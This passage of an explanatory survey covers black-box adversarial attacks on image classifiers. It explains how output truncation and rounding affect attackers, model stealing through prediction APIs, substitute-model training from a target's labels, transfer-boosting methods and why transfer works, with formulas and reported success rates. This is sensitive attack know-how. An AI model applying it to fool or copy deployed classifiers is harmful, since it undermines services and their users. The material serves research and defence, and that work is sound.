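# Black-box adversarial examples: transfer between models, and attacks that see only truncated model outputs

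## What a classifier returns and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A person still sees a cat after the change, for example, but the model's output moves from "cat" to another class. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, at first mostly with full access to the model. Companies that offer image recognition as an online service keep the model on their own servers, so a customer can only send a picture and receive an answer. An attack under these conditions is called a black-box attack.

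How much an attacker learns from each answer depends on what the service returns. Some services return a score for every class, many return only the few highest scores, and some return only a label. Returning less has almost no downside for a provider, and security guidance recommends it, but it is much less clear how well this protects a model against adversarial examples.

### From an image to a label

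An image reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. The complete list of probabilities is the prediction vector, a term used in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016). The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

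Suppose a classifier knows five classes and receives a photograph of a tabby cat:

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby | 4 | 54.60 | 0.641 |
| lynx | 3 | 20.09 | 0.236 |
| fox | 2 | 7.39 | 0.087 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.032 |
| toaster | −1 | 0.37 | 0.004 |

The third column adds up to 85.16, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, ln(0.641/0.236) is about 1, the difference between the logits 4 and 3. Anyone who sees the whole prediction vector to enough digits can therefore work out all the logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

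### Budgets, goals and measures of success

Here x is the original image, c(x) is its true label, f is the function that gives the predicted label, and δ is the change the attacker adds. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) define the two usual goals in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. If the target for the cat photograph is "toaster", an altered image that the model labels "lynx" is a failure, though it would count as a success in an untargeted attack.

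In both cases the change δ has to stay within a perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and what the budget allows depends on the norm used to measure the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used an l-infinity budget of ε = 0.05. This lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, where 0.05 is equivalent to 12.75, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 116 to 140. The network they attacked, Inception-v3, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which is 268,203 values. Shifting all of them by 0.05 produces a change with an l2 norm of about 25.9.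 Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change with an l2 norm of only 1, but that change is 20 times the l-infinity budget. Success rates under the two norms are therefore not comparable. Some attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of fixing a budget in advance, so their reported success rate depends on the cut-off the evaluator chooses.

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal. In their main tests, Ilyas and colleagues drew 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and picked a random target class for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned that class.

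The other standard measure is the query count, the number of inputs the attacker sends to the target model for one adversarial example. Queries take time and often money. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai's nudity detector, which cost at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Rate limits and the risk of detection can restrict an attacker to far fewer queries.

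### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which a class score changes with each pixel value. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may or may not be able to query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

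NIST's description of query access covers both "labels or model confidences", and for adversarial examples that difference matters a great deal. Both Ilyas and colleagues and Suya and colleagues divide black-box attackers further, by the feedback they get. For the cat photograph the levels look like this:

| Level of access | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|
| White-box | all parameters, and so the logits, the full prediction vector and exact gradients |
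| Full-score | tabby 0.641, lynx 0.236, fox 0.087, dog 0.032, toaster 0.004 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | tabby 0.641, lynx 0.236 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | tabby 0.641 |
| Label-only | tabby |
| No queries | nothing |

Most query attacks make a small change to the image, check how the output responds, and keep or discard the change. Suppose a change lowers "tabby" from 0.641 to 0.638 and raises "toaster" from 0.004 to 0.005. An attacker who receives full scores sees both differences, but one who receives only the top two (k = 2) sees just the first. An untargeted attacker loses little, because they need to follow only the falling score of the true class, which they can still see even at k = 1. A targeted attacker who wants "toaster" gets no direct sign of progress until that class enters the top k. Truncation, which means returning only part of the prediction vector, therefore hampers targeted attacks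 far more than untargeted ones, and targeted attacks built for top-k feedback have to start from an image in which the target class already ranks high.

If the returned scores are probabilities that sum to 1 over all classes, the k = 2 attacker can still work out that the three hidden classes total 0.123, but not how that total is divided among them. This does not work against a service such as Google Cloud Vision, which in 2018 returned at most ten classes with confidence scores that did not sum to 1.

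Label-only feedback is coarser still, because the output doesn't change until the label does. The term usually means that the attacker sees a single predicted label, but Ilyas and colleagues also use it for a ranked list of several labels without scores, such as the tags a photo application attaches to a picture.

At the bottom of the table, the attacker cannot query the target at all before sending the final input. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware for a victim whose detection system they cannot access. That attacker has to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it works on the target too. The same survey describes an attacker with unlimited queries, who has the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that protects its parameters.

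Research has covered these levels unevenly. Of the attacks Suya and colleagues surveyed, only one was designed specifically for top-k scores, although they consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed service. Much of what people believe about truncated outputs therefore comes from experiments that gave the attacker either more feedback or less.

In Ilyas and colleagues and in Suya and colleagues, "top-k" describes the feedback the attacker receives, but in *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) it describes the attacker's goal. In the untargeted version with K = 2, the attacker has to push "tabby" out of the first two places. In the targeted version, the attacker has to fill those places with two chosen classes, say "dog" and "toaster". Either goal is harder than changing the first label alone, but the attacker in *GSBA^K* reads the probability of every class throughout,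 so the results do not show what an attacker can do when a service withholds scores.

### Why services return less

Services most often truncate their outputs for practical reasons, not to prevent attacks. Google Cloud Vision draws its labels from a set of tens of thousands, and Suya and colleagues point out that a full list of scores would be of little use to an ordinary customer and would add network traffic. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes.

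The idea of withholding scores as a security measure grew out of work on the confidentiality of models and their training data. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed recognisable faces from face recognition models, given only a person's name. Their method, model inversion, searches for the image that maximises the model's confidence in that name. They remarked that the attack would seem impossible for a black-box attacker who received only a label, but the countermeasure they tested was rounding the scores rather than withholding them. When they rounded the scores of their simplest face model to steps of 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at steps of 0.1 it produced no image at all. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

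A year later Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used confidence scores to copy whole models. Their simplest case is logistic regression with two classes, where the returned probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))). This can be rearranged to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. If the input has d features, there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for the entire model. A multiclass version of the method copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

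The obvious defence is to return labels and omit the confidences, which Tramèr and colleagues called "prediction API minimization". This stopped the equation-solving attack, but an attacker could still copy the model. For regression models with several classes, a copy trained on labels alone reached more than 99.9% agreement on test data with 26,000 queries on average, about a hundred times as many as were needed with confidences. An attacker with enough at stake may still find that worthwhile.

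Shokri and colleagues explicitly considered truncation to the top k classes, separately from dropping all scores. They studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. On a model of shopping records with 100 classes, their attack was right 92% of the time with either the full prediction vector or the top three entries, 89% with only the top class and its probability, and 66% with the label alone. On hospital records, the figures were 83%, 83%, 82% and 73%, where guessing would give about 50%. Keeping only the top three entries made no measurable difference, and most of the protection came from removing the last probability. The label alone still leaked some information because the model made different mistakes on its training records than on new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*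 (2020) later reported that top-k restriction was ineffective against a baseline attack of this kind.

These percentages do not apply to adversarial examples. Membership inference uses what the model returns for a given record, while a query attack on an image has to track the scores over a long series of small changes to the image. The early papers do show that a short list of exact scores can be nearly as informative as the full list, and that returning only a label may make an attack harder without stopping it.

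### Truncation, rounding and noise

Measures that restrict a classifier's output remove different information, though discussions often treat them as one. Truncation deletes some entries of the prediction vector and leaves the others exact. Rounding keeps every entry but drops digits, so the cat's vector becomes 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.00. If "tabby" then falls from 0.641 to 0.638, the rounded score stays at 0.64 and even an untargeted attacker sees no change, whereas a truncated but exact score would show it. Adding noise keeps all the entries and digits but makes each entry slightly wrong, so the attacker cannot tell from one pair of queries whether a small change is real. Shokri and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by a number t, the temperature, before the softmax. With t = 5, the cat's probabilities flatten to 0.294, 0.240, 0.197, 0.161 and 0.108. Their order and the relative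 gaps between the logits stay the same, so an attacker who can read enough digits loses only the scale of those gaps.

Rounding the scores has a mixed record as a defence. It defeated the face reconstruction attack of Fredrikson and colleagues, but Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect their equation-solving attack on multiclass regression models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, though it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. *ES Attack* (2020), on stealing neural networks without access to their training data, found that rounding to two places did not hinder any of the model-stealing attacks it tested, and that rounding to one place weakened its own attack without stopping it. A separate literature covers defences that alter scores more deliberately, including noise meant to disrupt query attacks.

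Current guidance recommends several of these measures together and extends them from privacy to attacks in general. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI threats, reproduces an entry on output obfuscation from the MITRE ATLAS framework that lists restricting the number of results and reducing numerical precision as separate measures. HITRUST, a security certification body, requires organisations to make outputs less precise and less specific, for example by omitting or rounding confidences, so that an adversary cannot use them for optimisation. *Input threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends obscuring confidence to defend against input attacks, including adversarial examples, because many such attacks rely on rich output. OWASP adds that limiting access and output may not help if the attacker can use the same model, or a similar one, to prepare the attack.

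## Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker who obtains a substitute model similar to the target can do nearly all the work offline, without seeing any of the target's scores. The attacker computes how the substitute's output changes with each pixel, uses this to craft an adversarial example, and sends the example to the target. The attack succeeds if the example transfers, which means that it fools the target as well as the substitute. This often happens, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

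### Two ways to obtain a substitute

The simplest way to get a substitute is to use a model trained on similar data. Someone who wants to fool a photograph classifier can download a network trained on ImageNet, or collect labelled photographs and train a network themselves. Neither requires querying the target, so the provider cannot hinder this step by changing what the service returns. The attacker's main difficulty is finding the right data. Suya and colleagues report that the most heavily studied attacks of this kind assume the substitute's training data closely match the target's, and they cite evidence that success drops significantly without that match. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although many real attackers are probably in that position.

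The other way to train a substitute is to get the labels from the target. The attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the target, and trains the substitute on those inputs and the labels the target returns. This requires queries but no large labelled data set.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) sorts black-box attackers by how they get training data for a substitute model. A non-adaptive attacker knows the distribution of the target's training data and draws samples from it. An adaptive attacker knows nothing about the training but can query the target with chosen inputs. A strict black-box attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs, much like an eavesdropper on other people's queries. All three then train a local substitute and attack it with white-box methods.

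The survey has no experiments of its own. It applies its classes loosely, describing the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues as strict in one place and non-adaptive in another, although that attacker chooses the queries. None of the three classes depends on whether the target returns scores or labels, and the survey does not discuss truncated outputs.

### From gradient to adversarial example

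The attacker has white-box access to their own substitute, so they can compute its gradient exactly. They usually use the loss L(x, y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the substitute gives to class y for image x. If the substitute gives "tabby" a probability of 0.641, as in the earlier cat photograph example, the loss for the true class is 0.44. Increasing this loss lowers the probability of the true class.

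The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, does this in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c(x)))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient ∇ₓL, so every input value moves by the full ε, up if that increases the loss and down otherwise. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker has no reason to move any value by less.

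The effect can be large even if each value matters very little. Suppose moving one value from 0 to 1 would change the loss by 0.0001 on average. In an image of 268,203 values, shifting each one by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss adds about 0.0001 × 0.05 × 268,203 = 1.34 to the loss, which lowers the probability of "tabby" from 0.641 to about 0.17. This assumes the gradient stays the same throughout the step, which is only roughly true for a neural network.

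The iterated form of the method therefore takes T smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, c(x))))

The step size α is often ε/T, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which raises the probability of t.

Iterating makes the attack much stronger on the substitute, but it can make transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer methods. They crafted examples on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tried them on other models. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images, and the iterated attack fooled it on 99.6%. On VGG-16, which has a different design,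 the single-step attack succeeded on 54.6% of images and the iterated attack on only 36.5%, because the extra steps had fitted the change to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 does not share.

Some evaluations send the target model altered images stored as precise decimal numbers. A real attacker normally has to save the image as a file, which rounds or compresses the values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving examples in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before measuring transfer.

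### Training a substitute on the target's labels

The first practical attack of the second kind came from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker has no large data set and sees only the predicted label for each input. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to send. Nobody can query every possible image, and when the researchers tried random noise, the substitute failed to learn. They used the substitute itself to choose new inputs:

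1. Collect a small starting set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Query the target for the label of each input.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. Make a shifted copy of every input, add the copies to the set, and return to step 2 to label them.

The rule for making the copies is:

S₍ρ₊₁₎ = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S₍ρ₎ } ∪ S₍ρ₎

S₍ρ₎ is the training set in round ρ, and Õ(x) is the label that the target gives to x. J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the gradient of the substitute's score for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. Each copy is shifted in a direction that changes the substitute's score quickly, and the target's label for the copy corrects the substitute where its boundary is wrong. The set doubles every round, so n starting inputs require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. For 100 inputs, this means 800 queries after three rounds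 and 6,400 after six.

Papernot and colleagues first tested this on MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They could see only the labels it returned and knew nothing about the network's design. To attack it, they began training a substitute with 150 other MNIST images. After six rounds, the substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly. They used it to craft 10,000 adversarial examples with the single gradient sign step at ε = 0.3, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

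In another run, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After 6,400 queries, this substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's classifier. On a traffic sign model that the researchers trained themselves, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. An attacker can evidently use a substitute that isn't a good copy of the target.

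They repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using both neural networks and logistic regression as substitutes. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified, again at ε = 0.3:

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
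|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The middle row uses two refinements. One periodically reverses the sign of λ, which helps keep the copies within the range of valid images. The other stops the doubling after a few rounds and from then on adds copies of only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs. Over ten rounds, this reduces the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

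Amazon's service returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and kept only the label. The attack would therefore work just as well if the provider hid every score. Scores could still let an attacker copy a model with fewer queries, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for simple classifiers. The attacker needs to make the training queries only once, because they can use the same substitute for any number of images. If they make 10,000 adversarial examples, 800 training queries amount to 0.08 queries per example.

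The conditions behind these success rates favoured the attacker. The researchers trained the hosted models themselves, on small grey images in only ten classes. The limit on changes, ε = 0.3, was also six times the one that Ilyas and colleagues used for photographs, and it allows a pixel value of 128 on the usual 0–255 scale to become anything from 52 to 204. Smaller changes transferred much less often. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the transfer rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25. The rates for Amazon and Google also include digits that those models got wrong without any attack, about 8% of the total.

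The attack was untargeted, so the attacker had little control over which wrong label resulted. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8.

This way of building a substitute may not work for harder tasks. Suya and colleagues state that such methods fail for complex image classification. Newer methods that copy a model without any real data do better but need many queries. One of them needs at least four million on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

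The substitute attack defeated some defences that work by making a model's gradients useless. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network, which leaves it with very small gradients around its training images. The gradient sign step failed when Papernot and colleagues computed it directly on the distilled model, but it worked when they used a substitute, because the substitute had learned similar decision boundaries and still had usable gradients.

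They saw the same pattern with adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial examples to the training data. After training with small changes of ε = 0.15, the model misclassified 10.12% of examples computed on the model itself at ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those computed on a substitute. Training with ε = 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. This larger ε worked against both attacks because it made the model more robust to changes of that size, whereas hiding the gradient only protected the model from attackers who tried to use its gradient directly.

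### Support vector machines and decision trees

Many classifiers lack the gradients that neural networks and logistic regression have. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) also studied support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and devised ways to craft adversarial examples on each.

A linear support vector machine separates each class from the rest with a flat boundary. The weight vector w[k] for class k points at right angles to that boundary, so the shortest way across it is straight along w[k]:

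x_adv = x − ε · w[k] / ‖w[k]‖

A decision tree tests single values in sequence, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. The attacker looks for a nearby leaf with a different class and changes only the values tested on the way there. In the experiments, this changed the image by about 1% on average, measured by the sum of absolute changes, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on networks, logistic regression and support vector machines. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image. To attack it, the attacker replaces the hard choice of a single neighbour with a smooth weighted average, which has a gradient.

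To test how much the training data affect transfer, the researchers split the MNIST training set into five parts and trained a model of each type on each part. At least 94% of adversarial examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models, compared with at least 49% for neural networks. Adversarial examples transferred somewhat less often between models of the same type for support vector machines, trees and nearest neighbours.

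Adversarial examples also transferred between model types. Of the examples made on logistic regression at ε = 0.25, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine, 87.42% a decision tree, and 44.14% a committee of all five model types that decided by vote. Decision trees were the easiest to fool, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on the source of the examples. Neural networks were the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%. The lower ends of these ranges call for some caution because the examples made on trees contained much smaller changes. Still, the results show that an attacker can fool a model that has no gradient by using a substitute that has one.

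These results may help explain the figure for Amazon. Its documentation described the hosted model as logistic regression, the type most vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from another model of the same type. Google did not disclose what type of model it used.

Some types of model work poorly as substitutes. Papernot and colleagues trained support vector machines on labels from other models. When the target was a neural network or logistic regression, the substitute's labels matched the target's on only about 12% of test digits, where guessing would give 10%. Neural network substitutes matched most targets on 77% to 83% of digits, but matched decision trees on only 48%.

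### Making examples transfer better

An example fitted to one network may exploit a quirk that other networks don't share. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked several substitutes at once by averaging their predicted probabilities and computing the gradient of the result. They hoped that a change that fooled all the substitutes would also fool an unknown model. This mattered most for targeted attacks, in which the target must make the same specific mistake as the substitutes. The paper reported that 18% of their targeted examples transferred to Clarifai's image classifier. That rate is low, but the attack needs no queries to the target, and hiding the target's scores does not lower the rate.

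Later work has mostly tried to stop the attack from fitting its substitute too closely. One approach is to add momentum, a running sum of past gradients that smooths out sudden changes of direction:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients the attack keeps, and dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts them all on the same scale. Related methods average the gradients of nearby images, or look for a region where the loss stays high in every direction, so that the example is more likely to fool a slightly different model.

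With input diversity, the attacker instead alters the image before computing each gradient, by randomly resizing and padding it, shifting it, rotating parts of it or mixing in another picture. An adversarial change that depends on exact pixel positions then helps little, so the attack produces changes that work more generally.

Other attacks target the features a network computes in its middle layers, since separately trained networks may have more in common there than in their final scores. An early example, FIA, covers random parts of the image to estimate which features matter most for the true class, then suppresses those features.

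The attacker can also improve the substitute. Some methods change how the gradient flows back through it, for instance by favouring the shortcuts that carry information past a layer. Others retrain it so that its gradients follow the general pattern of the images in each class.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these approaches on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps. The table gives misclassification rates for the basic methods and some of the strongest later ones, all with ResNet-50 as the starting substitute. ViT is a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's.

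| Method | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Iterated | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Iterated with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
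| Feature loss (BFA) | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| Retrained substitute (DRA) | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| Many random transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Replacing the plain iterated attack with OPS raises the error rate on ViT from 7.5% to 90.6%, with the same budget and starting network. Old success rates for untargeted transfer are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do today. These conditions still favour the attacker, because the substitute and the targets all sort images into the same ImageNet classes.

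The last column, where the rates stay close to 40% for the four simplest methods, is harder to interpret. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, and the adversarially trained model probably got many of these photographs wrong before anyone altered them.

Averaged over all 13 models in the benchmark, OPS scores highest at 91.2%, followed by DRA at 86.4%, MEF at 77.5% and BFA at 71.6%. The best method that trains a separate network to generate the changes reaches 75.1%, and the best ensemble method 74.1%. Including the substitute itself raises all these averages, and the ensemble methods used four of the 13 models as substitutes. Several newer momentum variants did worse than VMI-FGSM, an earlier method that averages 52.7%, and Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

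Targeted attacks remain much harder even with 300 steps. The best method in the benchmark, L2T, chooses a combination of image transformations at each step. It made VGG-16 output the chosen label for 80.5% of images and ViT for 41.5%, but the adversarially trained model for only 0.2%. The plain averaging method of Liu and colleagues succeeded on no more than 0.9% of images for any of the four transformer models. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer still depends heavily on having a substitute that resembles the target.

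### When to stop the attack

Researchers usually compare attacks by running them for the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for an attacker, since extra steps use only computing time on the attacker's own machine. They ran a set of targeted attacks against DenseNet201, another image network, for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

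The examples fooled the substitutes almost immediately in nearly 100% of cases, but their success rate on the target kept rising long afterwards. For MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with input diversity, success on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when the attack ran for enough steps. An attacker who stopped as soon as the substitute gave the chosen label would have missed much of that gain. Further steps increase the substitute's confidence in the chosen class, which probably helps the attack tolerate differences between the two models.

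Measuring by time also changed which attack looked best. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM with the same number of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same time. The 2026 benchmark has a similar problem, because it fixes the number of steps even though some of its strongest methods compute many gradients in each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask future studies to report how much computation attacks use.

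More steps do not always help. Against an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the substitute kept rising until the end of the run. The attacker can't determine when to stop from the substitute's label or loss. With even a few label queries, the attacker could test examples from several points in the run on the target, but an attacker with no queries has to pick one without testing it.

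## Why adversarial examples transfer and when they fail to

An input change computed on one model can fool another if both models respond similarly to small changes. Linear classifiers show how similar their responses have to be, because the effect of any change can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A worked example

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, s = w·x + b. Suppose it answers "cat" when the score s is positive and "fox" when it is negative. The inputs here have only five values. The attacker owns substitute A, and the target is either B or C:

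| Model | Weights | Angle to A's weights | Change in score at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (substitute) | 3, −2, 1, 2, −1 | 0° | −0.9 |
| B | 2, −3, 2, 1, 1 | 38° | −0.7 |
| C | 1, 3, 2, 2, −1 | 78° | −0.3 |

To turn "cat" into "fox" on A, the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of A's weight for it, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1). All five changes lower A's score, by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. On B, the first four lower the score by 0.8 and the last raises it by 0.1, because B's last weight has the opposite sign to A's. On C, the second change raises the score by half as much as the other four together lower it.

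Whether the label changes also depends on the margin, which is the score before the attack. If the score on B starts at 0.6, it ends at −0.1 and the label changes to "fox". If it starts at 0.8, it ends at 0.1 and the label stays "cat", although A's label would have changed from the same starting score. The attacker can overcome the larger margin with a larger change to the image. From 0.8, B's label changes once ε exceeds 0.114, and C's once ε exceeds 0.267.

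With an l2 budget, the attacker's best change points directly opposite A's weight vector. It lowers A's score by ε‖w_A‖ and the target's by ε‖w_target‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors. All three models have weight vectors of the same length, so the angle alone determines how far the target's score falls relative to A's. B's score falls 79% as far and C's 21%. If θ were more than 90°, the change would raise the target's score and strengthen its "cat" classification.

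Real images have far more values, so the changes can be much smaller and still add up to the same effect, as in the earlier gradient sign example. The angle between the models matters just as much.

### Near-linearity and shared directions

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to apply. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. On this account, networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier barely depends on which examples it learned from. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrated this with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

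In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear account by checking whether different models make the same mistakes. They crafted altered digits on a deep network and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and to an RBF network, which responds only near particular points and is far from linear. When both the deep network and the other model were wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap supports the linear account. The RBF network also gave the same answer as the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, so they concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component too. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

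*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the literal version of this account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper reports that an image and its gradient sign version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity along the path, but transfer only requires the slope to stay roughly similar from one region to the next.

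If adversarial examples lay along a single direction, a small difference between two models would stop transfer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, therefore counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. They first proved that if each direction must have at least a fraction α of the gradient direction's effect, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can qualify, provided the input has at least that many values. For example, if a fifth of the gradient direction's effect is enough to change the label, up to 25 perpendicular directions can fool the model.

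On MNIST digits, with changes of l2 norm 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions on one fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type long standard for photographs, they found an average of only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 fooled the second network. The budget of 5 was also generous, because moving a digit about 4 towards the nearest real digit of another class was enough to change the label on their logistic regression model. *PubDef* (2023) later found some evidence of a similar low-dimensional pattern in changes made to CIFAR-10 photographs on adversarially trained models, but it plotted only three images.

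Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. Between two ordinary networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32, while the distance from an image to the first network's boundary was 1.64. An attacker who moves an image about a fifth further than is needed to fool the substitute will therefore often cross the target's boundary as well. This may partly explain why extra steps improve transfer long after the substitute has been fooled.

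In one experiment, researchers made adversarial examples without a substitute model. They averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each test digit a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Some adversarial directions evidently come from the data, so anyone with similar images can find them.

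### Fragile features in the data

Similar boundaries make transfer possible, but they leave open why separately trained networks would share the same weaknesses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute it to patterns in the training images that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, it is useful if

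E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has picked the worst change within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses both robust and fragile features. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar fragile features, and a change that reverses those features then fools both.

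To show that fragile features really do carry information about the classes, they trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

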